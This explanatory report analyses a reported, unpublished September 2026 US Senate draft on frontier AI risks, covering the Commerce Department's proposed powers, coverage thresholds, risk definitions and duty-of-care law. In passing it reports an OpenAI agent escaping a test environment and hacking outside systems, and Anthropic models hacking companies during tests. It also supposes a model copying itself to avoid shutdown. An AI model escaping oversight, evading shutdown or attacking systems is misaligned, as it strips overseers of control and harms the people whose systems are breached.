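# Commerce Department powers over unsafe AI models in the Senate draft of September 2026

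## The senators' talks and what is known of the draft

In September 2026, US senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune negotiated a bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Catastrophic risks are those of very large harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. According to press reports, the bill would require developers to take reasonable precautions against such harm. The commerce secretary could ask them for proof and send government auditors to test their models, and the US government could stop the release of a model it judged unsafe. The bill would also displace some state laws on AI. Nobody has published its text, and almost everything the public knows about the draft comes from a few aides and lobbyists who spoke to reporters anonymously.

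### The negotiators and the Commerce Department

Thune, a Republican from South Dakota, is the Senate majority leader and has the main say over which bills reach the floor. Cruz, a Republican from Texas, chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees the Commerce Department. Klobuchar, from Minnesota, was the senior Democrat in the talks. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, more than the Republicans have, so a bill of this kind needs Democratic support. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who leads the Democrats on Cruz's committee, was mostly absent from the talks.

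Before a bill reaches a vote of the full Senate, its sponsors may circulate a discussion draft, which is bill text sent out for comment before formal introduction. Once introduced, the bill usually goes to a committee for markup, a session at which members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it on. The Senate draft reached only the first of these stages, and it was circulated privately. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, reported that leading AI companies and advocacy groups were already giving congressional staff feedback on the text. A fair number of people outside Congress had therefore read it by September.

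The Commerce Department handles trade, export controls and technical standards. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing AI models, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI, at the administration's request, gave only a small group of approved partners access to its GPT-5.6 series for about two weeks while CAISI did further safety tests. OpenAI then released the models. A White House official said that the administration had given no formal "green light", since companies take part voluntarily and need no permission. The Senate draft, as reported, would replace some of this voluntary cooperation with legal duties.

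When the talks began, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had left after three months in the job, and Arvind Raman, the head of the standards institute, was standing in. Reuters mentioned the department's "in-house AI safety researchers" in its reports on the draft but did not say that the government auditors would come from that group.

Cruz was not an obvious sponsor, because in 2024 he opposed a bill to give CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, a statutory basis. The institute had been set up in the Commerce Department under President Biden, and the bill had support from both parties and from industry. Cruz objected to the bill as an extension of the Democrats' regulatory approach, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024), and at a markup proposed replacing all of it with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI executive order and anything similar. Less than two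 years later he was negotiating a bill that would give the same department power to inspect private companies' models.

### The reported provisions and who stands behind them

Nearly all the detail about the draft comes from two Reuters reports by Courtney Rozen. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (September 11, 2026) described the first four provisions below. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (September 14, 2026) added the last two.

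- A duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm to others. Two Senate aides described it, and one aide said that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks".
- A release block, meaning an order that stops a developer from releasing a model. One of those aides and a "source familiar with the deliberations" said that negotiators wanted the government to have this power over certain models deemed unsafe.
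- A challenge in federal court, open to a company whose model the government wants to block. A Senate aide and a lobbyist involved in the negotiations told Reuters of the courts' role.
- Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, for state rules on certain risks from AI models. Two Senate aides stood behind this on September 11. On September 14 Reuters attributed it to a Senate aide and a lobbyist.
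- A proof request, by which the commerce secretary could ask a developer for evidence that it meets the duty of care. The sources were one Senate aide and one lobbyist.
- Government auditors, whom the secretary could send to test companies' products directly. The same aide and lobbyist described this power.

The number of sources is unclear because Reuters did not say whether Monday's aide was one of Friday's two, or whether the "source familiar with the deliberations" was also one of the lobbyists. Reuters's account of all six provisions rests on at least four people (two aides and two lobbyists) and at most eight. Other outlets added little. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), published on the technology site The Next Web, repeats the terms Reuters reported, so it is not a second confirmation.

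Aides and lobbyists also have their own reasons for talking. A lobbyist who dislikes a provision may describe its most drastic form to stir up opposition, and an aide may float an idea to see how people react. There is no sign that this happened here. But both Reuters reports stressed that the senators were still negotiating, so even an accurate source could describe only where the talks stood that day.

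The senators said less on the record. Klobuchar told Reuters that she wanted the agreement to include "requiring developers to work with government experts to verify and test models". That fits the use of auditors, though "work with" is milder than letting the secretary send in an inspector. Cruz wrote on X about legislation to "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which supports the general aim and perhaps a narrow version of it. In the September coverage, none of the three senators spoke publicly about a duty of care, a release block or preemption.

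No text has been published, so nobody outside the talks can check any definition, threshold, deadline or penalty. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable" precautions. It is also unclear who would hold the strongest power, which is to block a release. Reuters reported that the commerce secretary could request proof and send auditors, but it attributed the power to block a release only to "the U.S. government". It reported on both days that the exact structure of the government's power was still under discussion. The power to block a release could belong to the secretary, to another official, or to a judge acting at the government's request.

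One other report does connect a blocking power with the department. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, a short item from a financial news service, summarizes reporting by the Capitol Hill outlet Punchbowl that the AI company Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department "an ongoing injunction power". An injunction is a court order that forbids someone to do something. This account is second-hand, and Punchbowl's sources were again anonymous. Still, it comes from different reporters than the Reuters account, which makes it somewhat more likely that at least one version of the draft gave Commerce a part in blocking models.

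### From the cancelled markup to the standstill

The talks were under way by July, a month that hurt AI companies' reputation for controlling their models. Lau and colleagues report that an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. At a hearing the same day, Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*).

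Cruz had meanwhile called off a markup planned for before the recess. Stan reports that he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. Franklin Square Tech Weekly's *It's the Final Countdown* reports that Cruz confirmed the delay while lawmakers were still negotiating mandatory safety testing, government oversight and risk mitigation. Both accounts can be true, but the second suggests that the frontier-AI bill was not ready for a vote anyway. Testing and oversight were still unresolved six weeks later.

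The Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune bill returned to the news in the second week of September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had quit, in part because the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". On September 10 Gold reported that the warning had jolted some lawmakers and that the senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. Her sources thought it was the only bill with a chance before 2027. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that Congress should act before it adjourned and should prefer meaningful action to a perfect policy.

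The optimism lasted about a day. On September 11 Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported disputes over how far the legislation should go, but still called the bill the most likely vehicle for action that year. Cantwell had raised her concerns on X, and she wanted the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. Reuters wrote that she had "weighed in" on the legislation. On September 15 Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that she was not part of the negotiations at that point but had given feedback in the past. It also reported that she opposed preempting state law if the federal standard were too weak. Cantwell, the committee's leading Democrat, might therefore well have opposed a deal between Klobuchar and Cruz at markup.

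Thune gave the bill cautious support. On Monday, September 14, he told reporters that Congress could "put guardrails around those types of more consequential threats" without harming the country's position in the AI race. On Tuesday he called the bill the "right approach" but added that it remained to be seen "if it gets any traction". Aides told Roll Call that the draft built on an AI bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. Thune's deputy, majority whip John Barrasso, said he did not see a solution that would reach a vote, citing the short time left and other priorities. Several senators said that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that Tuesday.

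By then, the two Republicans whose support the bill would need after passing the Senate had both spoken against new rules. President Donald Trump called the alarm over AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also said that existing powers over the companies were enough. Reuters took this to suggest that Trump would not sign a bill with new rules for AI, and considered the measure unlikely to become law even if Congress approved it. That inference is reasonable, but neither Reuters nor Roll Call reported a threat to veto this particular bill.

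Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, controls the House floor much as Thune controls the Senate floor. He said that the industry's warnings about human extinction were overstated and that the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate". Someone who trusts self-regulation would think the Senate draft's duty of care, backed by federal auditors, unnecessary. Johnson also argued that the United States would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development, but this has little bearing on the draft, which as reported contains no moratorium. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the coming recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

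The negotiators also had little time. Rozen noted on September 11 that the House would sit for only one more week before the November 3 midterm elections, and the Senate for about three. On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the window for action before the elections "essentially shut", though a few senators were still trying. By September 29 the talks had stopped. Cruz and Klobuchar both told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the session between the election and the start of the new Congress. He added that this frustrated him.

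### Since the standstill

That same week, a Republican objection blocked a smaller AI safety bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, while two of his other bills passed the Senate, Belmore (2026) reported on October 1 in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

The talks over the Senate draft may have resumed in October. According to a Punchbowl report summarized by Newsquawk, the three senators were close to proposing their bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. The company objected to the injunction power and wanted the bill to require public disclosures about the risks of its systems. Newsquawk's item is undated, but the company news that appears with it is from late October. If the Punchbowl report is also from then, the senators would have got past the September standstill and then stopped again. If it is from July,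 it would help to explain the cancelled markup. Either way, the dispute it describes was over what the law would require and how the government would enforce it, not over whether to have a law.

No text of the Senate draft has surfaced since, nor has any sign of its introduction or markup. At the end of November, *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) cited a *New York Times* report that bipartisan efforts were gaining momentum but that fights between committees over jurisdiction were slowing them. The article, on a small technology site, is weak evidence by itself, but it describes many proposals and no consensus bill, as the better-sourced reports from September do. The Senate draft is not among the three proposals it identifies as the clearest.

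Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported in early December that, following the election, Democrats are preparing to take the majority in both the House and the Senate in January. Two of the three negotiators will then lose their posts, Thune as majority leader and Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, would ordinarily be next in line for the chair. Bills that have not become law by then lapse with the old Congress, so anyone who wants to revive the draft in 2027 will have to introduce it as a new bill, quite possibly before a chair who thought the September version too weak.

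The lame-duck session that Cruz spoke of has begun, and in principle the committee could still act before it ends. Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune have made no known public statements on the draft since the election, so it is unclear whether they are still negotiating. Others in Congress are already organizing for the new session. Newsweek reports that two House Democrats and a Republican are launching a caucus on AI safety and innovation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects the next few months to be "an intense time for AI legislation".

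## Which developers and which risks it would cover

The public knows even less about whom the Senate draft would cover than about the powers it would create. On September 11 Rozen wrote that the bill would apply to AI models "with the most advanced capabilities", and that the American companies with the most advanced models include Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Rozen's article three days later named only Anthropic and OpenAI, but Google's omission probably has nothing to do with the negotiations. The names are Rozen's examples, and nobody has said that the draft lists companies.

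Rozen attributed most details of the draft to aides or lobbyists but gave no source for the phrase about capabilities. The phrase could be a close paraphrase of the text, in which case coverage would depend on what a model can do. It could also be shorthand for a number in the text, such as an amount of computing power. No threshold of any kind has become public.

### Revenue, computing power and capability

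A law on frontier models can determine which developers it covers by their revenue, the computing power used to train their models, or the models' measured capabilities. Lawmakers often combine these criteria.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, combines the first two. The law, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as a general-purpose model trained on broad data. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". The law's heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

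The closest federal text, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, uses the same two thresholds. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. It adds a second revenue test, under which a company must take in more than $50 million a year to be a frontier developer at all. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compares the House draft with state laws and finds that, apart from the $50 million test, the thresholds are largely the same in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

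SB 53 also provides criteria for comparing the three kinds of test. It requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, how complicated it is to determine this, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

Revenue does well on all of these. Computing power does fairly well, since a company plans its training runs in advance, but outsiders cannot easily check the figure. Capability does badly because nobody knows for certain what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. For the Senate draft, a capability test could also be circular, because the commerce secretary might have to test a model to find out whether the law allows that testing.

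Capability has one large advantage over revenue, though, which is that it can still identify dangerous models when training gets cheaper. Revenue is a reasonable proxy for danger only while rich companies alone can afford to build dangerous models. Even now, investors can fund a laboratory for years before it sells anything. The rule on affiliates helps if a large company controls the laboratory, but not if the company has only a minority stake.

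A compute threshold goes out of date in a different way, because the computing power needed for a dangerous ability can fall. If it halves every year, a model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 in two years. It would then no longer be above the threshold, but would be just as dangerous. Distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, can reduce the computing power needed even faster. The threshold could also cover models that nobody considers dangerous, if companies use more than 10^26 operations on them as chips improve.

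A capability test would cover a dangerous model no matter how little it cost to train. But cheaper training would make the test harder to apply, because more laboratories, including some the government does not know about, could build such models, and someone would have to test them all.

"Most advanced" is a relative standard. When better models come out, last year's best model drops out of the group, even though it can do as much harm as when it was released. A fixed standard, such as the ability to give expert help with a biological weapon, would keep it in. If Rozen's phrase is close to the real text, whether the Senate draft uses a relative or a fixed standard may matter more than any number in it.

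In SB 53, California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed. The law's yearly review produces only recommendations, so the legislature would still have to change the thresholds. Under the House draft, the director of CAISI would make similar recommendations every year from 2028.

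### Four developers as examples

The table applies the tests to OpenAI, Meta, Zhipu and an imaginary new laboratory. Zhipu is a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Developers of such models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model.

| Developer | Revenue above $500 million | Training above 10^26 operations | "Most advanced capabilities" |
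|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Likely by now | Unclear |
| New laboratory with $20 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations | No | Yes | Depends on the model |
| Zhipu | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear overall, but close to the frontier in hacking |

The draft would very likely cover OpenAI. The company's revenue passed $10 billion in 2025, and few people would doubt that its largest models are above the threshold, although it does not usually publish training figures.

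Meta took in about $200 billion in 2025, but it reported that training the largest of its Llama 3 models, from 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is well under half of SB 53's threshold, so that model alone would not have made Meta a frontier developer. Its newer models have probably exceeded the threshold. Under the Senate draft, Meta's coverage would depend on how many companies "most advanced" includes, and Rozen left Meta out both times.

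The new laboratory has some duties under SB 53 because it counts as a frontier developer, though not a large one. It has none of a frontier developer's duties under the House draft because its revenue is below $50 million, even if it has raised a billion dollars from investors and has the best model in the world.

Zhipu is the hardest case. The prospectus for its Hong Kong listing gave its revenue for 2024 as about 312 million yuan, or some $43 million. It has grown since, but it would have had to grow more than elevenfold to reach $500 million. Its training compute can be estimated with a common rule of thumb: six operations for each active parameter (a weight that the model uses at a given step) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. For GLM-5, a model that it released in February 2026, Zhipu reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens. That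 gives

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (2.85 × 10^13) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 operations,

or about a fifteenth of the threshold. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, and Zhipu's later models may have taken more.

Zhipu appears to fall short on both numbers, but it has built a model that alarms the US government. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described the model, Zhipu's newest open-weight release as of September, in a November joint report with another House committee. According to an American frontier developer that the foreword does not name, the model could independently build complete cyber exploits (working attacks on software flaws) at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back from general release five months earlier because it judged the model too dangerous. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, called Zhipu's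 model the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date.

The institute's finding supports only part of the claim, since a model can be the best open-weight model without equaling Mythos Preview. That comparison comes from a competitor of Zhipu that has an interest in strict treatment of Chinese models. Even so, a law based only on SB 53's thresholds might well miss such a model, while a fixed capability test that included hacking would probably catch it.

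On paper, SB 53 and the House draft could both cover a Chinese developer such as Zhipu. Neither limits its definitions to American companies. SB 53 uses the term "person", and the House draft uses "entity". Both also define "deploy" broadly enough to include giving others a model to copy or modify, which is what publishing weights does. But American law might have little effect on Zhipu in practice, because Zhipu can publish its weights from China and no American order can recall copies already downloaded. Zhipu kept releasing models after it was put on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that face export restrictions. Nothing in the press reports shows how the Senate draft would treat foreign developers.

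### Chinese models inside American companies

House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported on November 20 that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. The findings came from a joint investigation by the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar of Michigan, and the Homeland Security chairman, Andrew Garbarino of New York, both Republicans. They had opened it in April with a focus on Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

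Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customized versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. According to company figures in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help Airbnb with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash reported that it had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers and had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It estimated that replacing one model that was embedded in a larger system could take six months.

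Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize, and perform nearly as well as the best American ones. The chairmen concluded that no American open-weight model offers the same combination. They also reported that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation, and that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect the outputs of American frontier models. If so, a compute threshold has another weakness, because part of the work behind a Chinese model was done in an American company's training run and does not count toward the Chinese model's total.

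The chairmen's warnings about security are more debatable than their account of adoption. The House Homeland Security Committee wrote that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. It also cited an attacker who breached several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea within days in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. The attack is evidence that a criminal misused a Chinese model, but it does not show that Airbnb's or DoorDash's use of such models is dangerous. The committees themselves said that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

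Airbnb and DoorDash also said they had paid Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreements with them. A regulator therefore cannot cut off the models by stopping payments. The chairmen's remedies mostly target users or support American competition. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, an inventory of the AI components in a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure.

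A law on developers might also cover American companies that alter Chinese models, depending on how it counts computing power. SB 53 counts the original training run together with fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This could mean that a company that fine-tunes another company's model must count the computing power used in the original run. Airbnb, whose revenue is far above $500 million, would then become a large frontier developer if it customized a Chinese model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It could also mean that a company counts only its own computing, which would leave Airbnb far below the threshold. The House draft fits the second reading better, since it adds up the original run and the changes made by the developer "of such model". If the Senate draft borrows either wording, whether it covers companies like Airbnb could depend on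 which reading applies.

### The risks that senators have named

The negotiators described the risks differently. Cruz's post gave the narrowest description, "biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar spoke of government oversight of "the greatest risks posed by AI models" without listing any. An aide told Rozen that the risks on which the bill would override state law included a "bad actor" using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. That matches Cruz's description, but the aide offered it only as an example, so the list may be longer.

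Cantwell wanted the list of risks to include cyberattacks. Under her plan, the national laboratories would assess whether models could "enable sophisticated cyberattacks" or help to develop biological or nuclear weapons. Roll Call reported that a separate bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for the risk of adverse incidents, including loss of control. Loss of control means that a model acts in ways its developer or user can no longer direct or stop.

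SB 53 and the House draft cover all of these dangers, but only above a certain scale. In SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

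- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or acting in the same unsupervised way to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

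The House draft by Obernolte and Trahan keeps SB 53's figures of 50 people and $1 billion but drops the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. If a model acting without supervision stole $2 million from each of 600 companies over a year, the $1.2 billion total would meet the House draft's threshold, but it would meet SB 53's only if a court treated the thefts as one incident. The House draft's weapons clause is also a little broader, since it covers help that is not expert-level as long as that help is not publicly available. FPF found that New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk much as California does and also require a single incident.

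### What a narrow list would miss

A list of risks as narrow as the one in Cruz's post would cover a model that breaks into computer networks only if the target were something like a nuclear plant or a laboratory that stores dangerous pathogens. Anthropic's models broke into the networks of three companies in tests the company disclosed in July, but the list would not cover those break-ins because they involved no biological or nuclear threat. It would not cover the South Korean bank breaches either.

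Cantwell's wording would cover both kinds of case, because a model can "enable" an attack whether or not a person is directing it. Under SB 53 and the House draft, coverage depends largely on how much a person oversees the model. If the South Korean attacker directed the tool at every step, the breaches would fall outside the clause on cyberattacks, however much the banks lost. If the attacker only picked the targets and left the tool to work, they might fall inside it. In the Anthropic case, people set up the tests without realizing that the models could reach real companies, and a court would have to decide whether that was "meaningful" oversight. A senator who wants the bill to cover criminals who use AI tools therefore could not simply copy California's clause.

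Some of the lists would not cover every model that acts against its developer's instructions. The OpenAI agent that escaped in July did so, but it also broke into outside systems, so a list that included cyberattacks might cover it anyway. Cruz's and Cantwell's lists would not cover a model that copied itself to a server it could already access instead of shutting down when its developer told it to, because it would not have attacked anyone or helped anyone build a weapon. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would include this behavior in the government's tests, and SB 53 and the House draft explicitly name it as evading control.

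Even there, someone would have to show a foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses, which is hard when the model has done nothing yet except escape. The House draft's incident-reporting rules partly make up for this by treating any loss of control of a frontier model as a "critical safety incident", even if it causes no harm. Under California's SB 53, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. SB 53 also has a separate category, absent from the House draft, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls outside a test, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The model that copied itself would therefore be reportable under the House draft, but in California that might depend on whether it had also deceived its developer.

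There are reasonable arguments for a short list. Senators of both parties can agree that AI models should not help anyone build a nuclear weapon. Hacking is harder to regulate because almost every strong coding model has some ability to find security flaws, which is useful both to attackers and to companies trying to fix their software. Loss of control is harder still, since it is unclear how an auditor would measure the risk. A short list would also limit the Commerce Department's power, which matters to people who worry about government control over which models companies may release.

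The main argument against limiting the bill to biological and nuclear threats is that it would leave out the incidents from the summer that helped create support for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter in which it and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards. The letter cited models "escaping human oversight and even committing cybersecurity crimes" as a reason to examine models before companies deploy them, even internally. These groups already wanted strict rules, but Rozen also reported that concern in Washington had grown after AI agents deviated from human instructions and hacked outside systems.

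The choice would also affect the states, because the bill would need a list of the risks on which it overrides their laws. If that list matched the one for the duty of care and both were short, states could still regulate hacking and loss of control. If the list of overridden risks were longer than the list for the duty of care, neither the federal duty nor state law would cover some risks.

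## The duty of care and the proof the secretary could request

The Senate draft would require developers to take reasonable precautions against whichever risks it lists. This duty of care comes from negligence law, which deals with careless harm to others. Drivers owe reasonable care to other people on the road, and surgeons to their patients. Judges and juries have worked out what reasonable care means in millions of ordinary cases, but hardly any of them resemble the release of a frontier model.

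### Reasonable care in negligence law

A person who sues for negligence normally has to prove duty, breach, causation and harm. Suppose a developer releases a model without checking whether it will help people make a pathogen, and a terrorist group uses the model to make one. A victim's family would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care to strangers, that it breached the duty by skipping the check, that the breach caused the attack, and that the family suffered a loss that the law compensates.

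Causation would probably be the hardest element to prove. The developer could argue that the group would have found the same information in textbooks, or that the terrorists, not the missing check, caused the deaths. Congress could settle in one sentence whether developers owe a duty, but people would still disagree about what counts as a breach.

In 1947 Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, put the test for breach into algebra. The case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner had to keep someone aboard if the burden of doing so (B) was less than the probability that the barge would break away (P) times the resulting loss (L):

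B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so lawyers and economists usually take P to be the amount by which a precaution reduces the probability of harm. Take a $50 million program of extra testing and safeguards, and a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. If the program cuts the chance of the catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, its expected benefit is

1/10,000 × $1 trillion = $100 million.

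If a program cuts the chance of a $1 trillion harm by 1 in 10,000, its expected benefit is $100 million. That is twice the program's $50 million cost, so reasonable care requires it. If the program cuts the chance by only 1 in 100,000, the benefit is $10 million and the developer may skip it. The break-even point is a reduction of 1 in 20,000.

Nobody can measure a difference that small. If developers had released 30,000 comparable models without a catastrophe, that record would show with 95 percent confidence that the chance per release was below about 1 in 10,000. Developers have released far fewer frontier models than that, and the next one will differ from all of them.

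An analyst therefore has to estimate the probability from parts, such as the chances that someone attempts an attack, that the model gives them help they lacked, and that the attack then works. Tests mostly provide evidence about how much the model helps. If each of the three estimates is three times too high, their product is 27 times too high. The two cases above differ only by a factor of ten, so an error that large could easily change whether the developer must pay for the program.

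The size of the loss matters just as much. For a loss of $1 billion, the figure for property damage in California's SB 53, the same $50 million program would have to reduce the chance of harm by five percentage points. Federal agencies often value each prevented death at more than $10 million when they write safety rules, so a pandemic that killed a million people would count as a loss of more than $10 trillion. Reducing the chance of such a pandemic by 1 in 100,000 would be enough to require the program.

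Courts do not have to use Hand's formula, and they often tell juries only to ask what a reasonable person would have done. Juries may also consider what is usual in the trade, but a developer could not rely on having done what its competitors do. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tug owners liable for not having working radios that could have warned them of a storm, although most of the trade did without them.

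### A request before harm and a lawsuit after it

After an accident, a court can ask whether a particular precaution would have prevented it, but the commerce secretary would have no accident to examine. A proof request therefore leaves out causation and harm and covers only whether the developer is currently meeting its duty of care.

The main reason to ask that early is that no company could pay for the worst outcomes. A developer worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, even if it causes $1 trillion in damage. If a $50 million program would cut the chance of that damage by 1 in 10,000, Hand's formula requires it, because it prevents $100 million in expected damage. But the program saves shareholders only $10 million, so they would do better to skip it. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a developer too little reason to guard against the events the Senate draft is about. Compensation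 also does less to make up for a harm like a pandemic.

One advantage of lawsuits, though, is that the other side wants to find weaknesses in the developer's account and can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. With a proof request, the secretary's staff would have to look for those weaknesses, and they might have political reasons to be lenient or harsh. Officials may be blamed for a disaster if they approve a dangerous model, but few people notice the benefits lost when they hold back a safe one. A secretary in an administration that opposes new AI rules might never send a request.

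The reporting supports two readings of the power. Rozen wrote that the legislation would require companies to demonstrate that they take reasonable precautions, which sounds like a standing obligation. In the same article, the aide and the lobbyist described a power to request proof, which might affect only the developers the secretary chose to ask. A request may also not be binding, and if developers can decline without penalty, the power adds little to the voluntary cooperation CAISI already gets.

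A statute would have to settle what "reasonable" means, which Reuters could not find out, along with several other things:

- Who sets the standard. Congress could write it into the law, have the Commerce Department issue rules, or leave it to the courts. If the secretary decides case by case, developers may learn what the standard is only when they fail to meet it.
- Who bears the burden of proof. In a negligence suit it is the person suing. The phrase "request proof" suggests that the developer would have to show that it was careful. When nobody can measure the probabilities well, the side with the burden will often lose.
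- Deadlines. A request might come before training, before employees use a model, or before its release. The law would also have to give the developer a date for answering and the secretary a date for deciding, because a developer cannot plan a release around an open-ended review.
- Confidentiality. Federal law already protects trade secrets that companies give to the government. The bill would still have to determine whether Congress, state officials or outside experts could see the evidence, and whether the developer could black out parts of it.
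- Penalties. Ignoring a request, giving misleading evidence and failing to take precautions are different offenses, and the law could punish each differently. Failing might also lead to a release block.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft in March 2026 that gives an idea of possible penalties. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), a law firm alert, reports that developers of advanced AI that did not take part in mandatory federal evaluations could face fines of at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. The minimum fine would ruin a small laboratory, but OpenAI could pay it out of its revenue.

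### What a developer could hand over

A developer could most easily send its safety framework, which is its policy for assessing and managing the risks of its models. Some states already require large developers to publish one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers frontier models as SB 53 defines them and models that European law treats as posing systemic risk. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal deployment, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

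A framework describes what a company intends to do, but does not prove that the company did it for a particular model. It may also barely cover models still in research, which can do damage too. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the model mainly responsible for July's break-in at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

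Test results are closer to proof because they concern a specific model. Before OpenAI lets employees use a new model outside its isolated research systems, it tests whether the model tries to get around security limits, and replays records of earlier coding work to see how the model behaves. But tests can become less informative as models improve. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment of its risks, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to measure how much better a new one was.

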